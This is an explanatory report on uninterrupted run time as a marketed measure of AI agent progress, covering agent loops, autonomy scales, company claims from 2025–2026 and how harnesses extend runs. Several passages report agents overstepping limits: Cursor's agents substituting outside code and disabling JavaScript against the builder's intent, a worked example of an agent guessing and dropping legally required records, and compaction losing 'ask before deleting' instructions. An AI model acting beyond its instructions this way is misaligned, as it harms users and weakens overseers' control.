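# Uninterrupted run time as a marketed measure of progress in AI agents

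## What does it mean to say that an AI agent worked for hours on its own?

Uninterrupted run time is the length of time an AI agent works without input from a person. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It can search files, write and run code or look things up on the web, without needing a new instruction for each step. Companies that sell agents include these run times in their announcements. The claimed times rose from seven hours in May 2025 to thirty hours that September and to days at a time in 2026. A claim such as "the agent worked for seven hours on its own" mixes together the size of the job, the speed of the machine and how often a person had to step in.

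### The loop

A language model alone can only return text. Tools let it act. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, supplies those tools, returns their results to the model and controls whether the work continues. The word "agent" had no settled meaning for years. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions on Twitter before choosing one for regular use: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025). This definition doesn't specify how long the loop runs or how often a person takes part.

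In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as run a command and report the output. If the response is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

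Anthropic's developer documentation gives a short example in which a model is asked to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. On the first pass, the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the program file and the test file. On the third, it edits the program and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence, and the loop ends. A run of several hours repeats this cycle many times. Developers can cap the number of passes or the money spent, but without a cap the loop continues until the model stops calling tools.

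Any claim about hours of work depends on how the loop ends. Bolin notes that the closing message may answer the request or ask a follow-up question, and that control returns to the user in both cases. The harness does not distinguish "finished" from "stuck". According to Anthropic's guide *Loop engineering*, an ordinary prompted run ends when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context from the user. Training can shift that judgement. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and a developer who trained a model to continue instead would get longer runs from the same loop.

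### Where a person comes in

A person starts the run by giving the agent a task. A detailed brief may cover points the agent would otherwise have to ask about, so some of the agent's apparent independence can come from the person's preparation.

People also approve actions. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A setting in the harness triggers these prompts, whether or not the model has any doubt about the step. A user can switch them off, which is called auto-approving, or use what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on most of its paid plans would start in that mode. The change removed a large class of human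 inputs and required no improvement in the model that does the work.

Human input can enter a run through a check-in or an intervention. In a check-in, the agent stops on its own initiative to ask a question, seek approval or report a problem. In an intervention, a person stops, corrects or redirects the agent. A check-in suggests that the agent noticed it lacked something it needed, while an intervention may mean that a person caught an error or only that the person changed the plan. An intervention doesn't always stop the run. A Claude Code user can type a correction while the agent works, and according to Anthropic, the model reads it as soon as the current tool calls finish and then continues. A long run can therefore include a good deal of steering without a single stop.

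Published figures depend on which of these events end the count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its agents, counts in "turns". A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. (The company's developer documentation uses "turn" to mean a single pass of the loop.) The study doesn't list approval of an individual action as an ending, so a turn may last longer than the time between one human input and the next.

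### Run time, uninterrupted stretch and human task length

Three quantities need separate names. Run time is the clock time from the start to the end of an agent's work on a job. An uninterrupted stretch is the clock time the agent works between one human input and the next. Human task length is the time a skilled person would need for the same job.

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, a job that would take an experienced engineer 10 hours. The agent starts at 9:00. At 10:10 it finds several thousand accounts marked "closed", which its instructions do not cover, so it stops and asks whether to carry them over. The owner answers at 10:30 that the firm must keep them for tax reasons, and the agent finishes at 11:20.

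Now suppose that the agent does not ask. It guesses that closed accounts are clutter, leaves them out and finishes at 11:00.

| | The agent asks | The agent guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Human task length | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Working time | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Run time, including the wait | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| Longest uninterrupted stretch | 70 minutes | 2 hours |
| Result | Complete records | Records missing that the law requires |

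The question doesn't change the size of the job or the amount of work, and it adds 20 minutes of waiting to the run time. Only the longest uninterrupted stretch gets shorter, falling from two hours to 70 minutes. Anyone who compared the two runs by that figure alone would prefer the one that lost the records to the one where the question saved the job.

If the guess had been right, the question would have wasted 20 minutes and some of the owner's attention, and if the owner had been asleep, it might have delayed the work until morning. An agent that asks about every small choice loses much of the time it was supposed to save. Uninterrupted run time is a flawed measure because it doesn't distinguish needless questions from vital ones.

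Run time also depends on how fast the model generates output. Anthropic offers a fast mode for its model Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, which would shorten the agent's two hours of work but not the 10-hour human task length. A better agent may therefore have a shorter run time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the "time horizon" the evaluator publishes is a human task length, though readers often mistake it for a run time.

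### Capability and autonomy

An agent's capability, meaning how well it performs, can vary separately from its autonomy, meaning how far it acts without people. Confusing the quantities above comes from assuming that an agent works alone for longer because it is more capable. Capability does matter, since an agent that loses its way after five minutes would get little done in an afternoon. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), a review of ways to grade autonomy, found that researchers have used measures of both. Some graded systems on tasks that take people minutes, hours, days or months, and others by the degree of human oversight.

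*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, treats capability and autonomy separately. The paper ranks systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A separate scale has six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but does not determine which one people use. A developer might build an AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously, or might allow it different degrees of autonomy in different settings. The paper compares this with driving, where a learner or an examiner will have reason to want a car that does not drive itself, even when cars can do so everywhere.

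Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision. They define it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and they name their five levels after the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels to sort agents by risk, traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment.

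Feng and colleagues give the agent the same model, tools, computer and request at every level. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They keep these constant to show that the choice is independent of ability.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand | Plans and directs all the work |
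| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes a share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does the other tasks and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and carries out the research, and asks which literature to explore further | Gives preferences and feedback, and can pause the agent |
| 4. Approver | Works alone except at obstacles such as a login, and before consequential steps | Supplies credentials and confirms or rejects |
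| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report and works around every obstacle | Watches a log and holds an emergency off-switch |

The level 3 agent would run uninterrupted for much shorter stretches than the level 5 agent, although the two are the same model with the same tools. For the reverse case, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, running continuously and unsupervised in the background of an application. It could run for weeks, but the length of the run would not indicate how much the agent can do.

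The authors also do not rank the levels from worse to better. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps without a user to step in. They allow for two exceptions. If the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user may introduce mistakes that the agent would have avoided, and in a closed environment the agent's errors cannot affect the outside world.

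The two frameworks disagree about whether an agent at the highest level of autonomy should consult its user. For Feng and colleagues, the user of a level 5 agent has no means of involvement except an off-switch, so an agent that stops to consult belongs at a lower level. *Levels of AGI* describes a fully autonomous system that still "knows when to consult humans", and recommends that a test for AGI include the ability to know when to ask for help. On that view, a well-judged question is a sign of competence, and a measure that penalizes it is measuring the wrong thing.

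Feng and colleagues also propose a test of autonomy that doesn't measure time. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the testers repeat the tasks with a user who approves or rejects actions, then with one who gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The amount of help in that round determines its autonomy level. Unlike a count of hours, the result depends on whether the work succeeded. But the procedure fits poorly with their own thesis, because it rates an agent by the least help it needs. A very able agent could reach level 5 even if its developer had set it to consult people often.

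What an agent does in practice also depends on the people who deploy it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that an organisation should cap an agent's autonomy at the level of accountability the organisation is prepared to accept, regardless of what the agent can do. Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design. A seven-hour uninterrupted run therefore depends on all of these factors.

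Companies nevertheless present independence as a property of the product. According to Willison, OpenAI's press pack of October 2025 defined an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". By that definition, a product that stops to consult someone is slightly less of an agent. A company can lengthen the uninterrupted run by building an agent that needs less help, but also by setting it a bigger job, switching off approvals or training it to ask less. Readers can't tell from the hours alone which of these the company did.

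## What have companies claimed, and what did they disclose?

Most of the run times that companies have published since May 2025 are for work that no outsider saw, and few come with an account of what people did while the agent was working. The run with the fullest public record, an attempt by the software company Cursor to build a web browser in a week, also drew the harshest criticism because critics had access to the code.

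### The claims of 2025

The seven-hour figure comes from *Introducing Claude 4*, Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4. In one sentence, among endorsements from other customers, Anthropic reported that the Japanese technology company Rakuten had tested the model with "a demanding open-source refactor running independently for 7 hours". Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Anthropic did not name the software, describe the finished work or say whether anyone had helped.

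Anthropic's customer case study, *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code*, appears to describe the same run and supplies many of the missing details. Kenta Naruse, an engineer at Rakuten, asked the agent to implement a method for extracting activation vectors (the numbers that represent a model's internal state) in vLLM, an open-source library for running language models. According to the case study, the library has 12.5 million lines of code. The agent finished in a single seven-hour run, and its results matched those of a reference method with 99.9% numerical accuracy. Naruse wrote no code during that time, recalling, "I just provided occasional guidance."

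Seven hours was therefore the run time. The guidance may never have stopped the agent, but it was human input, so the longest uninterrupted stretch was shorter than seven hours. Nobody has published how much shorter. Anthropic also did not estimate how long the job would have taken an engineer. In the key results at the top of the case study, it calls the run "sustained autonomous coding" and claims 99.9% accuracy "on complex code modifications", which is much broader than the underlying comparison with one reference method.

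Four months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that its own staff had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". Anthropic named no task, showed no output and did not explain what it counted as focus. A customer testimonial on the same page cites "30+ hours of autonomous coding", with no more detail. Press reports at the time linked the figure to a chat application of about 11,000 lines of code, which the announcement does not mention.

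The seven-hour figure comes from one customer's job on one library, and the thirty-hour figure from four months later comes from an unspecified set of tasks at Anthropic. The two figures therefore don't establish a fourfold improvement. The September release also included new tools for managing an agent's memory, which Anthropic promoted as letting agents "run even longer", so some of the increase may have come from the harness.

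On 19 November 2025, OpenAI reported in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* that it had seen the model work on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. It credited compaction, which shortens the agent's working history so that the agent can continue. OpenAI added that the model would keep fixing its mistakes and "ultimately deliver a successful result", but gave no success rate for runs of that length. Its only example is a trimmed, sped-up video of the model refactoring Codex's own code. Internal evaluations usually have no user to consult, so the model may have run without human input because the tests provided none.

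In the same announcement, OpenAI also described the model as faster. On one coding benchmark, it used 30% fewer thinking tokens (units of text that a model generates while reasoning) than its predecessor at the same effort setting. Because OpenAI did not describe the size of the jobs that took more than 24 hours, the run time alone is not evidence of improvement. The company told developers that reviewing the agent's work before using it becomes more important as tasks get longer. Under that advice, developers shift their attention from the middle of the job to the end, and the advertised hours do not include the time they spend on the review.

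### A browser in a week

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, raised the claimed run time to close to a week. It had given a system of agents the goal of building a web browser from scratch, and the system wrote more than a million lines of code. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin, the engineer who ran the experiment, describes how the system worked. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks. Worker agents each took a task and finished it without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh.

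In an interview published later that month, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents were working at once on the browser, called FastRender, at the peak. Had the system stayed at that level all week, it would have used about 336,000 agent-hours, or 38 years of agent time. A week of clock time therefore greatly understates the total work, but it also overstates what any one agent did, because the system kept starting agents afresh, which Lin still needed to stop them from drifting off course.

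When Willison asked about the longest run without human intervention, Lin replied that there was "no way to steer it". Once the system had its instruction, a person could only stop it. No other company in this period was as clear about human input. But the system was designed to run without further input, so the lack of it doesn't show that the agents needed no help, since they had no way to ask for it.

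The agents did run into questions that a person could have answered. The browser was supposed to be built from scratch, but the agents used an existing library, Taffy, for part of the page layout. Lin had not intended this and attributed it to the instructions, which did not specify how much the agents should write themselves. One agent switched JavaScript off, and another added an existing JavaScript engine because it was waiting for other agents to finish the one they were writing.

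The dispute began when Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works" and, as quoted in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, that "It ran uninterrupted for one week". The post drew more than six million views. Two days after Lin's account appeared, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to compile the code, or turn it into a program that runs, had failed with 34 errors. The programmer also found that none of the last 100 commits, or saved changes, compiled cleanly. Cursor had supplied no working version that others could test. The programmer conceded that the company had never explicitly said the browser worked, but objected that its screenshot and its talk of "meaningful progress" gave that impression.

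By 19 January Cursor had added instructions for building the program. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser window, which he described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post named after Lin's. Google's home page and Willison's own site were legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches such as a huge plus sign beside a search button. Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser mainly with AI by 2029, and he thought this result was roughly what he had in mind.

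Lin's interview partly explains the failed builds. The system let agents save code with small errors, because requiring every commit to compile would have kept them waiting for one another. Lin said that the errors stayed at a steady rate and that agents usually fixed each one within a few commits. At the peak, agents were making thousands of commits an hour, a pace at which 100 commits would cover only a few minutes of the week. The critic was right about what Cursor had published on 14 January, but a sample of 100 commits was too small to support the further suggestion that the browser had never compiled. It is unclear how much repair work Cursor did before Willison's test, and whether people or agents did it.

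Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) scored the browser's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees, and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. It also estimated that developers would need about 110 person-years to write that much code. The firm sells the software it used for the analysis, and it did not test how well the browser displays pages. It cited an estimate that the agents had consumed 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices. Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer who used to work at Mozilla, told The Register that it was impressive the browser worked at all, but that it was "definitely not a good browser engine".

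*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, went on to build a rival browser by directing a single Codex agent for three days. The resulting 20,000 lines of code could display web pages without outside code libraries. Cursor's project would rank far ahead on uninterrupted run time, but the comparison suggests that a person's steering can replace a great deal of machine time. The comparison was not controlled, since the second browser was a smaller project and its builder had already studied the first.

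Cursor tried the same approach on its own product. Its agents spent more than three weeks moving the editor's code from one web framework to another. Lin reported that the result passed the automated checks but "still needs careful review". Another long-running agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor accepted that code for release. Both projects are probably better evidence of usefulness than the browser, since Cursor has to use the results itself, but they received far less attention.

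### From hours to days

Two Chinese companies also published run times for their models in April 2026. One claimed that GLM-5.1 could work on a single task for up to eight hours. The other, Moonshot, reported longer runs for its model Kimi K2.6 and gave more detail than its American competitors had.

In one of these runs, K2.6 worked for more than 12 hours on software that runs a small language model on a Mac. It made over 4,000 tool calls and raised the speed from about 15 tokens a second to about 193. In the other, it spent 13 hours on exchange-core, an open-source program that matches buyers and sellers in a financial market. It tried 12 strategies, changed more than 4,000 lines and nearly tripled one measure of throughput, from 0.43 to 1.24 million transactions a second. These reports are more useful than a claim of "more than 30 hours" because they name the software and give figures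 from before and after. Both jobs also suit an unattended agent unusually well, because it can measure the speed after each change and keep whatever helps, with little reason to ask anyone what to do next.

Kimi also described an agent that operated for five days, monitoring computer systems and responding to incidents. Like a person on call, such an agent may spend most of its time waiting, and the company did not disclose how much of the five days the agent spent working.

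When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it no longer gave a number of hours. It said the model could work autonomously "for longer than any previous Claude models", without a figure for either. The announcement also included a more informative claim from the payments company Stripe, that Fable 5 completed a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day. Stripe estimated that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. Together, the run time and the human task length show both the size of the job and the speed of the model. However, the estimate is the customer's own, and the announcement doesn't disclose how many people guided or checked the migration.

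The longest run in the announcement was by Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. It did "over a week of largely autonomous work" in genomics, assembling data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and training a model to recognise cells that do the same job in different species. According to Anthropic, the trained model outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. People gave only "high-level human input", which Anthropic did not itemise. In a week-long research project, that could include choosing the question and the method, and deciding that a result was good enough. Anthropic said it would publish the results in the coming months.

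The next release, Claude Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September with a run time from another customer. TechSpot reported that Ramp, a financial technology company, had run the model for 38 hours on a machine-learning task. In that time, the model revisited an earlier conclusion, launched six experiments and wrote up findings and recommendations. Machine-learning experiments can take hours to run, so the model may have spent part of the 38 hours waiting. TechSpot did not say what the research was about or how often anyone at Ramp stepped in.

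### Working while people sleep

The customer stories around Fable 5 focused on agents working unattended. In July, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) profiled Silas Alberti, head of research at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Alberti recalled going to bed after telling the agent "don't stop until I wake up" and finding in the morning that it had worked for eight hours straight. The article doesn't describe the task or the result, beyond Alberti's remark that the agent was "actually making real progress".

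The run lasted about eight hours, roughly a night's sleep, and the instruction ruled out a check-in. The account doesn't show whether the agent would otherwise have stopped to ask a question, or whether it should have. If Alberti judged the progress correctly, the agent could find useful work for that long. Cognition has reason to judge progress strictly, because it grades models on its own benchmark, which it designed to catch code that passes tests but would not hold up in a real project.

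Alberti also said that before Fable 5 an agent could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour". By then Anthropic had been advertising seven-hour runs for more than a year and thirty-hour runs for nine months. Cognition had endorsed Opus 4 at launch, and a testimonial in the Sonnet 4.5 announcement credited that model with "enabling Devin to run longer".

The account from Rakuten, which had supplied the original seven-hour claim, changed in a similar way. In the Rakuten instalment of Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Yusuke Kaji, who manages Rakuten's use of AI, describes agents that check their own work overnight and notice a mistake "before I point it out at 2 a.m. or 3 a.m." With earlier models, according to the article, leaving an agent alone on a task of several hours "was always a gamble", because a wrong first step could waste the whole run unless a person checked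 in.

The most likely explanation is that the launch figures came from the best runs, while Alberti and Kaji were describing what they could rely on. Both were also helping to promote a new model, which gave them a reason to judge the old ones harshly. Either way, according to the company that produced the number, a buyer in 2025 would have been wrong to take "seven hours" to mean that an agent could safely work unattended for most of a day.

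Kaji also makes the strongest argument in any of this marketing for keeping people involved. Rakuten's agents close issues about ten times faster than before, and the number of tasks keeps rising, so the company's progress increasingly depends on "a person closing the loop". Kaji wants the agents to need less steering during a run so people can spend their time on decisions only they should make.

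Cursor's engineers treated an early stop as a defect. Lin wrote, in explaining their choice of model, that Claude Opus 4.5 cut corners and stopped sooner than GPT-5.2, "yielding back control quickly", and that GPT-5.2 was much better at extended autonomous work. Lin did not say how many of the early stops were to ask a question and how many left work unfinished. In a system with no way to receive an answer, stopping to ask a good question would have had the same effect as quitting early. Lin also complained that agents "occasionally run for far too long".

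News coverage went further than the companies and compared the run times on a single scale. VentureBeat called the Opus 4 run a "marathon performance" and contrasted it with the "minutes-long attention spans" of earlier models. Its report opened by saying the new models raised the bar for what AI can do "without human intervention", although Naruse had been giving occasional guidance. In January 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), published in *Fortune*, said that early versions of ChatGPT could stay on task for a few seconds, better models for minutes and later ones for hours, which made Cursor's week-long run the next step. The headline added "with no human help".

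Sonnet 4.5's "more than 30 hours" and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's "more than 24 hours" can't be reliably ranked, even by length alone. Both figures are lower bounds, so the OpenAI run could have been longer, and the companies published no task that both models had attempted. Cursor's week isn't comparable to either figure because it came from many agents.

Bill Chen, an engineer who evaluates models at OpenAI, made a more careful claim. He told Goldman that the length of a task, together with an AI system's ability to complete it autonomously and coherently, was a "very good indicator of how intelligent and how general a system is". The claim is reasonable if "length" means how long the task would take a person. It is much weaker if "length" means how long the agent spent, which is probably how most readers of an article about a week-long run would understand it.

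### What outsiders could check

The table sets out the runs for which a company or customer gave a definite length.

| Model or project | Who spoke | Task | Duration | Human input | Reported result | Open to outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Rakuten, through Anthropic | Adding a method to vLLM | 7 hours | "Occasional guidance", no count | 99.9% match with a reference method | The original library |
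| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic and a customer | None named | More than 30 hours | No information | None | Nothing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | Internal evaluations | More than 24 hours | No information | "Successful", no rate | Nothing from those runs |
| FastRender | Cursor, through Lin | Building a web browser | About a week | None after the first instruction | A browser that partly works | All the code |
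| Kimi K2.6 | Kimi | Speeding up two programs | 12 and 13 hours | No count | Speeds before and after | The original exchange-core program |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Genomics research | Over a week | "High-level", no count | Outperformed a published model | Nothing before publication |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cognition, through Anthropic | None named | 8 hours | An instruction not to stop | "Real progress" | Nothing |
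| Claude Fable 5.1 | Ramp, as TechSpot reported | Machine-learning research | 38 hours | No information | Six experiments and a report | No output reported |

Only Cursor stated that people gave no input during the run, and only Cursor published enough for outsiders to test the result. Within five weeks, outsiders had found the broken builds, got the browser working and measured its code quality. Cursor's claim was treated more harshly than the others, but a company that discloses nothing has given no better evidence of success.

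Mathematical results can be checked more strictly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with several achievements, including a formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone with the files can run the checker, without having to trust Anthropic or a customer. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, but that takes much less work than reading the proof.

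The checker can confirm that the proof is correct, but not that the work took 30 hours, that one agent did it, or that nobody gave a hint during the run. To check those claims, outsiders would need a log with the time of every human message. A verified proof does show that the run produced something. For most of the testimonials, the only evidence of that is the customer's word.

### What the latest launches put first

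Run time has since become less prominent. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it presented the model as the likely start of artificial general intelligence and as "the world's best computer use model", according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Autonomy was still part of the pitch, because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opened with professional work, better results from fewer tokens, and cost. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, highlighted that Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

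Anthropic's launches moved in the same direction. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) focused mainly on Fable 5.1's price and customers' concerns. Anthropic had cut the cost of having the model refer back to already processed material by 75%, which makes long runs cheaper. In November, Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) led with Fable 5.2's benchmark records and 20% price cut. Anthropic's own introduction advertised output up to 30% faster than before. It also presented the 30 hours for Fermat's Last Theorem as a sign of speed, although the same number had been a sign of endurance in September 2025.

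Cost is a plausible reason for the change. A company that pays for every token gains little from a long run in itself, and Kaji's team at Rakuten judges models by the share of tasks they complete and the cost per task. Rivals had also matched the early figures, so claiming eight or twelve hours no longer set a model apart.

Further down its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic promotes a model that can run ambiguous engineering work "for days" and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. The page cites no specific run to support the phrase "for days." It also compares the model with its predecessors and rivals on 14 benchmarks, none of which measures how long a model runs.

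## How is a long run produced, and what does its length show?

An agent given a large job will often do part of it and then stop. The long runs in company announcements therefore depend on the harness as well as the model. Developers have to let the model keep working, carry its progress forward and restart it when it stops.

### What keeps an agent working

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and several hours of commands, files and error messages exceed that limit. The usual remedy is compaction. OpenAI says that when a GPT-5.1-Codex-Max session approaches the limit, Codex automatically shortens the history, tries to keep the most important parts and gives the model a fresh context window. It repeats this until the task is complete. OpenAI also trained the model to work across several windows, so the ability to continue past one window lies partly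 in the model and partly in the harness.

Most harnesses compact by having the model summarise its work, then deleting the history and continuing from the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied how early models had to compact during long jobs such as replicating a research paper. The timing made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the paper replications when it compacted early and often, and about 0.60 when it compacted late.

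The summaries lost rules more often than results. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary had lost about one of the three rules, and the tenth had lost nearly two. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule did not come back. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its files to recover what it was building, but those files often don't record what it was told not to do.

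An instruction to ask before deleting anything is the kind that can be lost when an agent's context is compacted. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier test, mostly of open models with smaller context windows, in which constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction only about 17% of the time. An agent may therefore act more independently during a long run simply because it has lost the instruction to check in.

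Files survive compaction, so developers have agents keep notes in them. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which ran coding agents for tens of hours, found that with compaction alone the agents became less active after a few hours and often idled. So it restarted each session every hour, with a message five minutes beforehand telling the agent to update its memory files. But notes don't fully replace a longer context window. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a test built from day-long tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a window of a million tokens than with 200,000, even though it had the same files available in both conditions.

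A main agent can also hand parts of the job to sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own context window, so the main agent's window fills more slowly. Kimi advertises that K2.6 can run up to 300 sub-agents at once.

None of this helps if the model reports that it has finished. In *Is this machine playing?*, the harness answered every such report with "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." A blunter method, which developers call a Ralph loop, starts a new session whenever the last one ends. Codex and Claude Code also offer goal modes, which retain an objective from one step to the next. *LoopsBench* (2026) compared four such loops on long coding tasks. The Ralph loop resolved 7.84% of them and the best of the four resolved 24.11%, so these methods can keep an agent running without getting it to complete most tasks.

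Tests can give an agent a better reason to continue than a standing order to keep working. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks. Whenever an agent said it was done, the harness checked the work and sent the agent back if the work failed. Runs that never passed accounted for 92% of these announcements. GPT-6 Astra, the best performer, typically first said it was done after seven minutes. Without the check, many of the three-hour runs would have ended within minutes.

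### A C compiler in two weeks

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, is the fullest public account of how such a run works. Carlini had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. It had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

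The harness was a few lines of script. It started a Claude Code session with permission prompts switched off, gave it a standing prompt and started another session when that one ended. The prompt told the agent to break the problem into pieces, track its work and keep going until the result was perfect. Carlini points out that the agent had no choice but to keep going, because the loop ran forever, although one agent did end its own loop by accidentally shutting down the program that ran it. Every session began in a fresh container with no memory, so the agents kept progress files for later sessions. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to choose a different one.

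Over two weeks, the 16 agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000 in model use. If all of them had worked around the clock, they would have run for 5,376 agent-hours, or about 2.7 hours per session. As with Cursor's browser, the total came from many short runs connected by files and tests.

The resulting compiler, 100,000 lines long, could build a working Linux for three families of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. However, it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its own assembler and linker, which complete the translation, were still buggy. The code it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking what already worked. *The Claude C Compiler*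 (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that automating implementation makes design and stewardship more important.

Most of Carlini's effort went into that kind of design. Carlini found test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, when new features often broke old ones, Carlini added automatic checks on every change. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux build and kept overwriting one another's fixes, Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler, which let each agent look for a different bug.

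A person twice worked out why progress had stalled and changed the agents' surroundings to restart it, without sending any agent a message. Counting only messages as interruptions would therefore put the uninterrupted run at two weeks. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly includes "Almost" in its title.

### The same work in fewer or more hours

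An agent that spends all 10 hours of a job generating text and code would produce the same output in 4 hours if the same model ran 2.5 times as fast, as in Anthropic's fast mode.

Real agents also wait for programs to finish, and a faster model doesn't shorten that wait. A run with *g* hours of model time and *w* hours of other time takes *g/s + w* hours when the model is *s* times faster. Li and colleagues found that agents spent between 48% and 76% of a run waiting for the model. If all of the model time shrank by the same factor, the 10-hour run would take between 5.4 and 7.1 hours.

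Models also differ in speed. In the same tests, an average step took 23 seconds with the fastest model and 141 seconds with the slowest, Hunyuan hy4. When hy4 solved a task, it typically took fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol (58 versus 68) but needed about two hours. METR notes that agents usually finish a job faster than a person would, so a long run may only mean that the model was slow.

Running agents in parallel also shortens the clock time. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, increased the number of worker agents from one to 15 and cut the clock time by a factor of about seven. They measure a run's length in tokens because clock time depends on the model's speed, the wait for tests and the number of agents working at once.

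Slow tests can lengthen a run without adding progress. Carlini found that Claude, which cannot tell the time, would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, and added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them. Repetition can also lengthen a run. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which a wrong setting made 98.3% of full summaries fail. The agents repeated work they had already done, and the average run grew by 36%, from 22 passes of the loop to 30. Judged by length alone, that increase would have looked like a gain in endurance.

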